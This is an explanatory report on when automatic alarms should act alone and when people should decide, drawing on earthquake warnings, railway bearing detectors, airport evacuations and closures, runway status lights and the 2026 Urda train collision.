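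The trains slow to about 27 mph (43 km/h), compared with a top speed of 70 mph (113 km/h). At a deceleration of 1 m/s², this takes 19 seconds from top speed, while a full stop would take 31. Slowing removes about 85 per cent of the train's kinetic energy in less than two-thirds of the time needed to stop, and the train can still reach a station.

BART's *October 16* (2025), which announces a drill, states that the system "removes human response time". People take over after the automatic response. BART normally holds its trains after an earthquake until it decides they can safely move to the nearest station. It makes exceptions for the Transbay Tube under the bay and the Caldecott Tunnel, presumably because waiting in a tunnel is less safe. Staff inspect the tracks, and the control centre tells train operators when to return to normal running.

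BART tests the system every three months with passengers on board, but there is little evidence of how it performs in strong earthquakes. When a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck near Napa at 3:20 a.m. in 2014, the system activated correctly, but no trains were running.

On 2 February 2026, a group of small earthquakes, the largest of about magnitude 4.2, struck near San Ramon. Hoodline's *East Bay Quake Jolts Commute as BART Slows Systemwide* (2026) reports that BART ran trains at reduced speed while it inspected the tracks, and warned of delays of up to 20 minutes across the network. This gives an idea of the delay before normal service resumes after a minor earthquake. Neither event shows whether slowing to 27 mph would keep a train on the rails in strong shaking.

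Phone alerts have a lower shaking threshold than the automatic slowing of BART's trains. After a June 2026 earthquake in Mendocino County, people in Oakland and Berkeley received alerts although they felt little, because alerts required only "weak" shaking (ABC7 San Francisco, *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake*, 2026). The difference makes sense because a needless alert interrupts someone for a moment, whereas slowing trains needlessly can delay a whole railway.

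### The false alert of 4 December 2025

Just after 8 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones as far away as San Francisco received the alert.

ShakeAlert's chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, said in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that the system is fully automatic and needs data from at least four sensors, about 20 km apart, before it sends an alert. People are on watch around the clock, but they checked the data only after the alert had gone out. They then removed the earthquake from the website, after anyone who was going to take cover had already done so.

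Data from five stations near the border between California and Nevada had caused the error. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives three separate reasons:

- Three stations produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the data processing centres.
- A fourth had a malfunctioning seismometer.
- A fifth, in a built-up area, reacted to local noise. This is common, but the noise is rarely strong enough to matter.

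*After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports preliminary findings that a faulty power system at one Nevada station played a role in the false alert. A scientist at the Berkeley Seismology Lab, which helps run ShakeAlert, said that the station had created problems with data transmission and that the system should have discarded the bad data.

The requirement for four sensors protects against false alerts only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose each of four stations has a one in 1,000 chance of giving a false reading at any moment. If their faults are unrelated, the chance of all four giving false readings at once is one in a trillion. If three of them share a connection that fails one time in 1,000, two faults are enough to produce four false readings, and the chance rises to one in a million. These figures are invented, but three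 of the five stations did share a communications fault.

USGS acknowledged that its software's safeguards against such signals "proved insufficient". Operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations while they investigated. Five members of Congress wrote to ask what checks the system made on unusual readings before it alerted the public (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). In January 2026, USGS was working to change how the software recognises and processes false triggers, and wanted to do so without slowing the alerts.

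The accounts from USGS and the press do not mention any railway slowing its trains because of the false alert. The predicted shaking suggests that BART did not, though BART has not confirmed this. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2025) predicted an intensity of 5 in Carson City, 4 in Reno and 3 in Sacramento. BART's tracks are further from the supposed epicentre than Sacramento, and its published threshold slows trains only when the predicted intensity is above 4. If BART's trains did not slow, the threshold protected the railway from an error that the sensors and software had missed. A false alert for an earthquake close to San Francisco would have exceeded the same threshold.

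According to Graff, this was the first false warning since ShakeAlert began issuing warnings in October 2019. One false warning in six years is a good record for an automatic system, but the long-term rate is hard to estimate from a single case. The frequency of damaging earthquakes also matters, and they are rare at any one place too.

Stricter filtering could make estimates of real earthquakes less accurate. When a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in December 2024, ShakeAlert's first estimate, 15 seconds after the earthquake began, was magnitude 5.6, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake releases about 125 times as much energy as a 5.6. The estimated location was only 10 km off, partly because a false reading from one station happened to improve it. Correctly filtering out that reading might have made the location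 less accurate.

The system can also wait for more stations before it sends an alert. Alerts already go out quickly, with a delay as low as half a second in a 2025 earthquake near Julian, according to Cal OES's *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026). A person who took 20 seconds to check the data would use up all the warning time in places such as Reno, where the false alert predicted shaking within about 12 seconds.

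### Graded alarms and the East Palestine derailment

A train's wheel bearings can take an hour to overheat, so a railway can send mild warnings to a person for review and severe ones directly to the crew. Norfolk Southern, a large American freight railway, had such a system when one of its trains derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024) describes a system of trackside detectors that measured the temperature of each bearing with infrared sensors. If a bearing was more than 200°F (111°C) hotter than the surrounding air, the system sent an "absolute alert" to the crew by radio and to a monitoring desk. Only the desk received lesser warnings, which covered bearings 170 to 200°F above the air temperature, bearings 115°F hotter than the one at the other end of the axle, and bearings whose readings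 were rising or had suddenly jumped.

The train had 149 cars, 20 of which were tank cars for hazardous materials. A bearing on the 23rd car failed after these readings:

| Time | Detector | Bearing temperature above the air | Who received an alert | Time to derailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 p.m. | Sebring | 38°F | Nobody | About 67 minutes |
| 8:13 p.m. | Salem | 103°F | The desk | About 41 minutes |
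| 8:52 p.m. | East Palestine | 253°F | The crew and the desk | About 1 minute |

One analyst staffed the desk from home on a 12-hour shift, watching alerts from the whole network. When the Salem warning arrived, the analyst was dealing with absolute alerts on three other trains and did not notice it. A security camera near the track at Salem recorded fire and sparks coming from the bearing, but the railway did not own the camera and had no access to the footage.

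Noticing the warning might not have helped, because the rules did not require anyone to stop the train after a single jump in temperature. The analyst only had to monitor the temperature, talk to the crew and email the operations centre, and had no deadline for doing so. If the analyst failed to respond, the rules did not provide for alerting anyone else. An inspection was compulsory only when several detectors showed that a bearing was getting hotter.

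The last detector measured the bearing at 8:52:45, and the crew heard the radio alarm 34 seconds later. The bearing failed within the next 41 seconds. The engineer was already braking for a red signal, so the alarm could hardly have changed anything. Even this alarm relied on the crew to stop the train. An automatic brake command might have saved the 34 seconds and reduced the speed a little, but braking would have had to start before the train reached East Palestine to make much difference.

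Thirty-eight cars derailed, including 11 of the tank cars, three of which leaked. About 2,100 residents had to leave their homes for five days. The Federal Railroad Administration found that a compulsory inspection after the Salem warning might have prevented the accident, and that the desk's procedures and staffing may have contributed to it.

Sending the Salem reading to a person was defensible, because 41 minutes is plenty of time for a review. The mistake was to let the train continue when nobody answered the warning. If the system had passed the unanswered warning to the crew after ten minutes, they would have had about half an hour to stop and look. That rule would also have stopped some trains with healthy bearings, and how many would depend on how often a bearing heats up once and then cools.

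The Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024) reports that Norfolk Southern put a second person on duty at the desk and was trying to add a third. The six largest railways promised to stop trains whenever a bearing was more than 170°F above the air temperature and to install detectors an average of 15 miles apart.

As Fortune (2024) points out, neither promise seems likely to have prevented this derailment. The reading at Salem was 103°F, well below the new limit, and the next reading was above even the old one. An average spacing of 15 miles still allows gaps as long as the 19 miles between Salem and East Palestine. Heat can take a while to reach the outside of a bearing, where detectors measure it, so a failing bearing can still give a low reading.

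Alarms also depend on people and wiring in other ways. NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, identified a miswired bearing detector and problems with the alarm desk's procedures and the crew's performance after another Norfolk Southern derailment, which caused about $6.1 million in damage. In a third case, the detector worked but the train still derailed. NTSB found that the crew knew a bearing had overheated but did not leave the car at the nearest suitable place.

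### Cameras and radar along Chinese high-speed lines

Unlike a warming bearing, a person or a fallen object on the track gives no early warning. China monitors its high-speed lines for these intrusions with software that combines video and radar. Liu Yan, an official at the National Railway Administration, said at a press conference in August that the system had about 56,000 cameras, at places such as tunnel entrances and the ends of bridges, and had handled nearly 310,000 valid alarms by April 2026 (An, 2026, *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作*).

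These numbers are large, but judging the system's accuracy would also require the number of false alarms and the number of intrusions it missed. There would have been about 34,000 false alarms if nine in ten alarms were valid, and about 2.8 million if only one in ten was. Staff might be able to manage the first number, but the second could lead them to ignore the screen. Liu also did not define "valid", so the total may mix people on the rails with less serious events, such as an object near a fence.

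It is also unclear what happens after an alarm. The published account does not mention any automatic stop, and "handled" could mean anything from a phone call to an emergency brake command. If each valid alarm had stopped one train for ten minutes, the total delay would have been more than 50,000 train-hours, so many alarms probably led to a milder response. This estimate does not show how the most serious alarms were handled.

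Liu described another system more clearly. During track work, AI monitors whether workers have crossed a boundary or taken off their helmets. When a train approaches, protective equipment automatically warns the workers by voice and vibration to leave the track. This warning needs no human approval because a false alarm interrupts the work only briefly. It only works if the workers can move, so it cannot replace stopping the train when an object has fallen on the line.

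The railway would have to know how many of its intrusion alarms are false in each kind of place before letting them stop trains automatically. A camera might be reliable enough at a tunnel entrance with few animals and little movement, but not beside a busy road. The national total doesn't show these differences.

### Forged alarms

Earthquake sensors and bearing detectors can stop trains by mistake, but people can also trigger a stop deliberately. In Poland in 2023, false radio stop signals halted trains automatically, with no check on who had sent them. Railway staff use the signal in an emergency to stop every train nearby without first working out which one is in danger.

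Equipment that stops trains whenever it cannot confirm that moving is safe protects passengers from most faults, but it also makes a stop easy to cause. The interlocking and automatic train protection do not prevent forged stops, because a stop breaks none of their rules. A forged stop is usually less dangerous than a forged permission to move, although repeated forged stops could strand passengers in tunnels or lead staff to ignore a real signal.

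In December 2025, an image apparently made with AI showed severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster, in north-west England. The railway stopped trains while staff inspected the bridge, which was undamaged.

People made that decision, so human review did not prevent the needless stop. Stopping first was reasonable, because they could not have ruled out the damage by examining the image more closely, and a train might have reached the bridge before an inspector did.

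Authentication is the main defence against forged commands. The sender attaches a code that only authorised equipment can produce, and the train or control centre rejects any command without a valid one. This would block a stranger with a radio, but not a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen key. A fault in the codes could also block a real emergency command, so the railway needs another way to stop its trains.

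Authentication also does not establish that a message is true. The ShakeAlert warning of December 2025 came from the genuine system but was wrong. A member of the public who photographs a real landslide has no railway key with which to authenticate the report. Reports like these need confirmation from an independent source, such as a trackside camera, a sensor on the bridge or the driver of a train that has just crossed it. A second copy of the same picture on another website is not independent confirmation, and neither are readings from three seismic stations that share a communications fault.

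As with other alarms, the railway can stop a train first and check the report afterwards. If a forged report could cause it to evacuate a station or send several trains to the wrong place, the railway has to confirm the report before acting, unless the delay would probably lead to deaths.

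## Operating records of automatic alarms and closures at airports and stations

Evacuating a station or an airport terminal means moving a crowd, so fire alarm systems in large buildings often give staff a few minutes to check before everyone has to leave. Other equipment there closes a door or turns on a red light immediately, without anyone's approval. Closing a whole terminal or airport by mistake does far more damage. At Munich and Heathrow, people made the decision to close.

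### Fire alarms that give staff time to check

The American fire alarm code, NFPA 72, normally requires the alarm to sound within 10 seconds after a detector responds, according to NFPA Journal (2022), the magazine of the National Fire Protection Association. The code also allows a "positive alarm sequence", which delays the evacuation while staff investigate. According to Electrical Contractor's *Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification*, the evacuation alarm sounds unless someone acknowledges the signal at the control panel within 15 seconds of the first detector responding. Trained staff then have up to 180 seconds to investigate, and the alarm sounds unless they reset the panel in that time.

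Suppose a smoke detector in an airport restaurant responds at exactly noon:

| What staff do | If there is a fire | If the smoke is from burnt toast |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acknowledges the signal | The alarm sounds at 12:00:15 | A needless evacuation starts at 12:00:15 |
| They acknowledge it after 10 seconds and reach the restaurant 90 seconds later | They start the evacuation by hand at about 12:01:40 | They reset the panel, and nobody has to leave |
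| They acknowledge it after 10 seconds but never reach the restaurant | The alarm sounds at 12:03:10 | A needless evacuation starts at 12:03:10 |

If staff press the button and then get distracted, people learn of a real fire 175 seconds later than if nobody had touched the panel. An airport that uses this sequence therefore needs staff free to walk to the detector, as well as someone at the panel. The code allows the delay only with a detailed response plan and official approval.

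The positive alarm sequence gives staff three minutes to cancel an alarm only if somebody shows within the first 15 seconds that they are there. With a simple veto window, staff would always have three minutes, so a fire could burn for that long at night while the control room was empty.

Evacuating by default makes sense only if ignoring a real fire is much worse than evacuating needlessly. The earlier evacuation example assumed it was five times as bad, which was too low a ratio to justify evacuating by default. A much higher ratio is reasonable in a crowded building, where a fire could kill hundreds of people.

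### Inspector Sands

Britain required fire detection and evacuation systems in its underground stations after the King's Cross fire of 1987, which killed 31 people. In London, the response to a station alarm often begins with a coded announcement: "Would Inspector Sands please report to the operations room immediately." Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, has confirmed that the fire alarm triggers this message automatically. Staff have two minutes to come to the control room, according to Metro's *All the 'secret' London Tube announcements* (2021), which quotes TfL's reply.

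The "Inspector Sands" announcement alerts staff anywhere in the station without telling most passengers that there may be a fire. According to Wikipedia's *Inspector Sands*, it may mean that someone has set off a single call point, a fire alarm button in a public area. Staff must then confirm the danger before anyone decides whether to evacuate the whole station. In a small building, by contrast, one alarm usually sets off every sounder.

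British stations and the American sequence both automate detection and the call to staff. The American panel then starts the evacuation by itself when the time runs out, whereas the British procedure for a single call point leaves that decision to people. The British evacuation announcement may still be a recording, according to TfL's *Emergency evacuation on the Tube*.

A check does not prevent every needless evacuation. At King's Cross in January 2016, a passenger heard a "Mr Sands" announcement and had to leave the station a few minutes later. City AM's *King’s Cross station reopened after “Mr Sands” alert and evacuation* (2016) reports that firefighters quickly found it was a false alarm. Underground trains did not stop there during the alert, so the people running them knew about the evacuation. The code is less useful once passengers know what it means, and another passenger posted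 "Inspector Sands is at Kings Cross. Everybody out."

The previous July, a false alarm emptied Westminster station and brought three fire engines, and a fire scare closed Liverpool Street for about half an hour the next day (FIA's *Westminster Station closed after false alarm* (2015)). News reports like these cover only the alarms that led to a closure, not those that staff checked and dismissed, so they cannot show how often the check works. To find that out, TfL would have to compare the number of coded announcements with the number of evacuations and real fires.

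### Fire doors and smoke control

A fire alarm panel can also close fire doors, start smoke control equipment and take control of lifts, as NFPA's *A Guide to Fire Alarm Basics* shows. These actions need no human approval. An electromagnet typically holds a fire door open, and the door swings shut when the panel cuts the current. People can still push it open, so closing it by mistake does little harm.

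Smoke control uses fans and vents to remove smoke or keep it out of escape routes. Mistakes can be more serious here, because a fan that clears one area may push smoke into another. In the earlier smoke alarm example, the dispatcher could hold the train in the tunnel. Fans that then started automatically and blew towards the tunnel would send the smoke to the passengers. A fixed fan program is safe only if its designers allowed for every place where a train might be standing, or if it receives the trains' positions.

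### Exit lanes that close by themselves

Passengers leave the secure part of an airport through exit lanes, and anyone who enters through one avoids the security check. Most American airports rely on guards to prevent this, but guards get tired and distracted. TSA's *Exit Lane Access Control* reports that 121 of the 449 airports under federal security rules have exit-lane technology.

In *Portland Int'l Installs Automated Exit Lane Breach Control System*, Garrett describes six automatic exit lanes at Portland International Airport in Oregon, three at each end of the terminal. The doors open when a passenger approaches from the secure side. If somebody enters from the public side, sensors and video software detect the movement, close the doors and alert the airport's communications centre. The other two lanes at that end stay open.

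It makes sense for the doors to act without approval, because a false alarm closes one lane while a missed intruder could force a terminal to be evacuated. Portland's airport still worked to reduce false alarms, since staff have to respond to each one. Some other systems mistook a passenger's backward arm swing for a person walking the wrong way. The airport added stereo cameras, which measure depth better, and the manufacturer used video recorded during the tests to correct the software.

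Only one passenger had tried to walk the wrong way through the lanes between their opening and Garrett's report, and the doors stopped that person. One attempt is too few to show how often the system would miss someone. Detectors at busier or more confusing exits are triggered far more often. American City & County's *Wrong Way Technology* mentions dozens of accidental breaches a day, with most people turning round when they hear the alarm.

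Under TSA requirements, exit lanes must also let passengers leave normally and must not confine them with an intruder. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a one-way corridor that locks if a traveller turns back, then plays a recorded message. Such a lock has to block the way back into the secure area but still let people out.

### Why escape doors must open during a lockdown

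In a lockdown, access-control doors, which normally open with a card or code, are used to keep an attacker out of part of a building. Software can lock these doors against entry within a second. If it also blocked exit, a false alarm could trap people inside, and a real attack could trap them with the gunman. A fire might also start during the lockdown, and people escaping smoke cannot wait for a control room to release each door. An escape door therefore has to open from the inside even when the software has locked it.

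That requirement leaves a gap in security. In August 2019, a man who had landed at Munich from Bangkok went through an emergency exit door into an area reserved for screened passengers. Police closed one level of Terminal 2, and also parts of Terminal 1 because they did not know at first whether he had taken a bus there. They found him fairly quickly, but airlines cancelled about 130 flights, according to The Local's *50 flights cancelled at Munich Airport after man skips security check* (2019). An alarm and a camera on such a door would show staff where to start looking, though they would not stop anyone from going through.

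Power failures create a similar conflict. Doors that unlock when the power goes off let people escape, but also let them into the secure area. The airport then needs guards at those doors until the power returns.

### Munich, 2018

The year before, Terminal 2 at Munich had closed on the first Saturday of the Bavarian summer holidays because a 40-year-old woman walked through security unchecked. A conversation with colleagues had reportedly distracted the inspector. DW's *Munich Airport chaos cost €1 million* (2018) reports that another guard noticed and asked colleagues to bring her back, but they could not find her. About 15 minutes later, security staff told a superior. The district government then heard about it and informed the federal police.

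Police learned of the security breach at about 6:45 a.m. and closed and evacuated the Munich terminal. The woman involved was already on her plane by the time the terminal was empty. It took seven hours for flights to start leaving again (DW's *Security breach cancels 200 Munich flights* (2018)). Over the weekend, airlines cancelled about 330 flights, stranding more than 32,000 passengers. About 700 people slept on camp beds, and paramedics treated several people as temperatures rose.

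The airport's director put the cost at more than €1 million, and The Local later reported that it ran into the millions. The airport handed out nearly 6,000 vouchers worth €50 each, or about €300,000. A court ruled that airlines did not have to compensate passengers who could not fly because of an anti-terrorism measure, so passengers bore part of the loss.

The 15-minute delay made the search much larger. At a normal walking pace of 1.3 metres a second, the woman could get about 80 metres from the checkpoint in one minute and more than a kilometre in 15. Closing the checkpoint exit in the first minute might have been enough to contain her, but by the time the police heard about her, she could have been anywhere in the terminal.

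Automating that early closure is harder than automating an exit lane, because the system would have to determine whether each person had completed every check, not just which way they were walking. In Munich a guard had already noticed the mistake, so a button that let any guard close the checkpoint without asking a superior might have worked as well as new software. Pressing it unnecessarily would delay the queue by a few minutes.

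Such closures are not rare. DW's *Frankfurt Airport reopened after evacuation* reports two evacuations at Frankfurt Airport within about ten days of Munich's. The first, like Munich's, came after someone had entered the secure area unchecked.

### Panic at JFK, 2016

The danger of evacuation itself is easiest to see when there was no threat to escape. On the evening of 14 August 2016, people in a café in Terminal 8 at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport (JFK) cheered loudly for the sprinter Usain Bolt's Olympic victory, and others mistook the noise for something worse. Newsday's *JFK security overhaul needed after panic in August* gives the times from an official review.

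The first emergency call, at 9:33 p.m., reported a "large disturbance", and other callers soon reported a gunman or shots. Police drew their weapons, which frightened passengers further, and some security screeners abandoned their posts. When a police commander arrived at 9:38, passengers were already evacuating on their own. Reports of a gunman then came in from Terminals 1 and 2. Some people ran through emergency exits onto the tarmac. Others boarded a Korean Air jet, and when airline staff deployed its escape slides, people may have mistaken the popping sound for more gunfire.

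Another 109 emergency calls followed, mostly from people reacting to each other and to the police. A program that treated each call as separate evidence would have rated a gunman as almost certain. The false ShakeAlert warning also came partly from readings that were not independent.

After the police established that there was no gunman in Terminal 8, they had no way to tell passengers and ground staff. Software that could quickly play the right message in the right terminal would have helped. A person would still need to confirm the facts first, because telling people to stay where they are could be fatal if a gunman were there. CBS News reported that the review called for a single centre to direct security across the airport and a mass self-evacuation plan for each terminal.

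Five months later, a real shooting at Fort Lauderdale airport in Florida led to a similar panic. The gunman killed five people and surrendered 85 seconds after the first shot. About 90 minutes later, false reports of a second gunman caused a stampede that injured 40 people, according to infonews.ca's *Lack of command stymied response to airport shooting*. Many ran onto the airfield through emergency exits. Airport Improvement's *Fort Lauderdale Int’l Shares Lessons Learned From 2017 Active Shooter Tragedy* (2018) reports that more than 50 people went to hospital with problems such as chest pains and broken bones, from either fleeing the shooting or the later stampede.

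A lockdown at Fort Lauderdale would have had to start within seconds to affect the shooting, but the false reports caused harm over a much longer period, which left time to check them. A fast police response does not necessarily prevent panic. At Los Angeles International Airport in August 2016, officers responded to another false report within a minute of hearing of it, but passengers still evacuated five terminals as the rumour spread (Los Angeles World Airports' *New Technology, Security Enhancements Critical in Response to False Active-Shooter Reports*).

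### Heathrow, March 2025

At Heathrow the danger was real, but its effects on the airport were hard to judge. A fire at the North Hyde electricity substation cut off one of the airport's three power supplies. NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), an investigation by Britain's energy system operator, gives the timeline:

| Time, 20–21 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:21 | A transformer fails and catches fire, and a standby transformer takes over automatically |
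| 23:49 | The other two transformers disconnect, and part of Heathrow loses power |
| 00:03 | Heathrow calls the local network operator and learns of the power cut |
| 01:11 | Heathrow's chief operating officer closes the airport |
| 01:56 | The network operator warns that power is unlikely to return within five hours |
| 02:00 | Heathrow's engineers start to reconnect the affected areas to the other two supplies |
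| 10:56 | All the terminals have power again |
| 13:30 | Safety checks begin for a limited reopening |

Automatic equipment handled the first failure as designed. But the standby transformer shared a circuit with the remaining one, so a single disconnection 28 minutes later cut off both. At the airport, generators started automatically and kept the runways and essential safety systems working.

A person made the decision to close Heathrow, 82 minutes after the power went off. Staff tried to reach the chief executive, Thomas Woldbye, but he was asleep and his phone was on silent, according to The National's *Heathrow chief’s phone on silent mode as fire caused airport to close* (2025). The chief operating officer had the authority to decide without him, according to Calder's *Review sheds light on decision to shut Heathrow amid substation fire*. If only the chief executive could have made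 the decision, it could have been delayed for hours.

Woldbye later explained the closure to the House of Commons Transport Committee. Aircraft could still have landed, but passengers would have had to stay on board because the terminals could not process them. The power cut had also affected security cameras, door locks and some fuelling safety systems (*Oral evidence*, 2025). The closure disrupted more than 270,000 journeys and cost airlines an estimated £100 million (City AM's *Heathrow ‘responded well’ to power outage despite sleeping CEO, report says*).

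Software could have recommended closure much earlier. Heathrow already knew that losing one supply would stop operations for a long time, and its plan allowed 10 to 12 hours for switching to the others. An earlier decision might have kept on the ground some of the 120 aircraft that had to divert or turn back. But if the network operator had restored power within minutes, an automatic closure would have disrupted flights unnecessarily. The software would also have needed its own power supply and sensors, because the airport's monitoring systems also failed. A prompt recommendation to the chief operating officer would have saved most of the time lost without committing the airport to a closure.

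Automating the power supply would have helped more than automating the closure. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks, also drew power from North Hyde, but its supply switched to another substation automatically, whereas Heathrow had to switch by hand. Woldbye estimated that a new ring of cables to provide full resilience would cost more than £1 billion. That is about ten times the airlines' estimated loss, so the ring would have to prevent about ten such closures to pay for itself, not counting passengers' losses.

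The main dispute was over when Heathrow could have reopened. Nigel Wicking, who represents the airport's airlines, told the committee that the runway and Terminal 5 had power and that the terminal could have received flights late in the morning. Woldbye replied that working lights did not make the terminal safe, because staff still had to confirm that the cameras, fire surveillance and emergency fuel shut-offs worked. Terminal 5 opened for a few flights at 4 p.m.

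Heathrow commissioned an inquiry led by Ruth Kelly, who concluded that other choices on the day "would not have materially changed the outcome" (Heathrow's *Kelly Review published*, 2025). The inquiry found that the airport could have reopened a couple of hours sooner at most (Travel Weekly's *Heathrow vindicated over shutdown for now*). Kelly was an independent member of Heathrow's board, which is a reason for some caution. Still, Wicking's argument was about a terminal with power, and he did not show that its safety systems were ready. Automatic self-tests of those systems could shorten the checks while leaving people to decide when to reopen.

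### Runway status lights

On runways, software already gives an urgent warning without waiting for a controller. Runway status lights are red lights set into the pavement at 20 American airports. A surveillance system tracks aircraft and vehicles, and the software turns the lights red when it is unsafe to enter, cross or take off from a runway. FAA's *Runway Status Lights* describes what happens at the runway entrances when an aircraft lands:

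1. When the aircraft is about a mile from the runway, the lights at every equipped entrance turn red.
2. The lights at each entrance go out two or three seconds before the aircraft passes it, so that the controller can move the next aircraft promptly.
3. Once the aircraft has slowed to about 80 knots, the lights stay on only at entrances it could reach within 30 seconds.
4. At about 34 knots, the system treats the aircraft as taxiing and turns off all the lights.

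A separate set of lights faces aircraft waiting to take off and turns red if another aircraft or a vehicle is on the runway or about to enter it.

An aircraft landing at 140 knots covers the last mile in less than half a minute, and sending the warning through a controller would use up part of that time. Eggert, Howes and colleagues, who helped develop the lights, point out that a normal situation can become an imminent danger within a few seconds, after an aircraft has moved only a few tens of metres.

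The software can use the lights to signal a pilot to stop, but the pilot still needs the controller's clearance to proceed after they turn off. A false red light usually causes only a short wait and a radio call. If the lights wrongly stay off, the normal clearance still protects the pilot unless the controller has also made a mistake. A supervisor can shut the system down if it disrupts traffic or seems unsafe, but has to publish a notice for pilots.

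Evidence on how well runway status lights work is mixed. The FAA's *Runway Status Lights Now Fully Operational* (2019) reports a 52 per cent fall in the average rate of runway incursions (an aircraft, vehicle or person being on a runway when they should not be) across 15 airports. The FAA also counted 15,484 "potential saves", but the announcement does not define the term, and few of these could have prevented a collision, since runway collisions are very rare.

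In *Analysis of Runway Incursion Trends*, Ison (2020) found no sign that safety improved at Los Angeles and Dallas–Fort Worth, two of the first airports with runway status lights. The FAA grades incursions from A, a narrowly avoided collision, to D, which has no immediate safety consequences. Incursions in categories A, B and D did not change significantly after installation, but those in category C, which leave ample time or distance to avoid a collision, became more common.

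Neither result is conclusive. Serious incursions are so rare that a study of two airports could easily miss a real improvement. For example, a fall from four incursions in the years before installation to two in the years after would halve the rate, but could well be due to chance. The increase in category C might come from busier traffic or better reporting. The FAA's larger sample makes chance a less likely explanation for its result, but other safety measures could have contributed to the fall. The FAA's manager of runway safety said that the lights had made incursions less severe, but that it was hard to prove an effect on their number (Aviation Week's *FAA Says RWSL Reducing Severity Of Incursions*).

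Some of the system's gaps are clear from its design. The software can respond only to traffic that the surveillance system detects, so the FAA asks pilots to keep their transponders on while taxiing. Before the lights were installed across the country, government auditors listed the need to equip ground vehicles among the remaining obstacles, according to AVweb's *Runway Lights Should Be Deployed*. Controllers may not be able to see the lights, so they may not know that a pilot has a red signal until the pilot tells them.

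The lights also have no connection to an aircraft's brakes, so a pilot can miss or ignore them, just as a train driver can miss or ignore a signal on a line without automatic train protection. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* notes that a few incursions have happened despite the lights, and they did not prevent the collision at LaGuardia, which also has them.

### What AI does in airport control rooms

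No software closed a terminal area without staff confirmation in the Munich, Heathrow or JFK cases. Portland's exit lanes come closest to doing so, but they close only one corridor. These examples don't rule out such a system at another airport, though current AI tools mostly help staff notice and understand events.

Aimee, a system on trial at Heathrow and at Singapore's Changi Airport, monitors aircraft using cameras around the airfield and transcripts of pilots' radio messages. When it detects a possible conflict, it alerts the controller, who decides what to do. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* reports that the system might one day make some of these decisions itself, if the British regulator accepts that it is safe.

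Warning a controller leaves less time to act than warning the pilot directly. Controllers' screens showed a warning at least 20 seconds before the collision near Washington's Reagan Airport in January 2025, which killed 67 people. The controllers tried to alert both aircraft but could not prevent the crash. Aimee could give earlier warnings because it can watch the whole airfield continuously, but someone still has to relay each warning to the pilot.

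In operations centres, generative AI can help staff hand over to the next shift and review incidents. The National Academies also describe language models that compare alternatives and help supervisors find patterns in security data. The Academies say airports adopt new technology slowly because they are complex, have strict safety rules and cannot easily interrupt their work to replace old systems.

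At Heathrow, a tool of this kind might have shown the power alarms, the call to the network operator and the 10-to-12-hour switching plan on one screen soon after midnight. It could not have supplied the missing fact of how long the fire would keep the substation out of action.

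## What accident investigations found about human and automatic decisions

Investigators can reconstruct an accident second by second from radio recordings, signalling logs and data recorders, so their reports are the best evidence of how much time people had and what the equipment showed them. In two accidents in 2026, on a Spanish railway and a New York runway, a person wrongly gave permission to proceed while the equipment was signalling danger. In some older cases, the equipment itself was wrong.

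### Urda, 2026

The high-speed line from Madrid to Seville uses LZB, a continuous form of automatic train protection. On 28 October 2026, LZB failed on part of the line. Twenty-two minutes later, an AVE high-speed train run by the state operator Renfe hit the back of a stationary train run by its competitor Iryo near Urda, in the province of Toledo, killing 69 people.

AITAT, Spain's independent accident investigator, published a first note the next day. The note contains no definitive conclusions, according to Bustos (2026), in *AITAT details Urda accident in first report*. Investigators had not yet interviewed the drivers or dispatchers, or read the trains' data recorders, so the sequence is preliminary and the speeds are estimates. Sáiz-Pardo (2026), in *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track*, gives most of the movements:

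| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:31 | LZB fails, and trains start to run under lineside signals |
| 08:36 | The control centre at Atocha, in Madrid, authorises the stopped AVE to proceed |
| 08:43 | First clear sign that the AVE is moving |
| 08:47 | The AVE is averaging 214 km/h |
| About 08:48 | The Iryo's driver tells the control centre that she is still stopped |
| 08:51 | The AVE reaches about 236 km/h, some 7.8 km from the Iryo |
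| 08:53 | The AVE hits the Iryo at an estimated 160 to 200 km/h |

Diario de Navarra's *Los audios del accidente de tren en Urda* (2026) puts the Iryo driver's call twelve minutes after the dispatcher confirmed the AVE's order, but this time is approximate.

When LZB fails, the dispatcher dictates a numbered order to the driver, who writes it on a form. González (2026), in *Los documentos que prueban el error en el protocolo ferroviario*, compares two of these orders. LZB-3 lets a train continue "on sight" to the next station signal, at no more than 40 km/h, so that the driver can stop short of an obstacle. LZB-4 tells the driver to switch LZB off and on again and then run normally, at up to 200 km/h, while a simpler backup system checks the train only at certain points.

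The dispatcher gave order LZB-4 to the AVE train. That order would have suited the Iryo train, which had a clear line ahead, but the AVE was behind the Iryo. According to laSexta's *Los controladores de Atocha ordenaron al AVE seguir el protocolo equivocado* (2026), the dispatcher was getting mixed up and asked the driver to wait a moment.

Before LZB failed, it had displayed a correct warning in the AVE's cab, a target speed of 000 km/h. In the drivers' rule book, this reading means that a train is on the line between that point and the next station's entry signal. The driver reported the reading to the control centre and asked whether the order really meant normal running, and the dispatcher said that it did.

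The lineside signals could not make up for the mistake because both trains had apparently stopped in the same section of track, as Bustos (2026) explains in *One month since the Urda tragedy*. The signal that normally keeps a second train out of the section was therefore already behind the AVE, and the next signal ahead was where the Iryo was standing.

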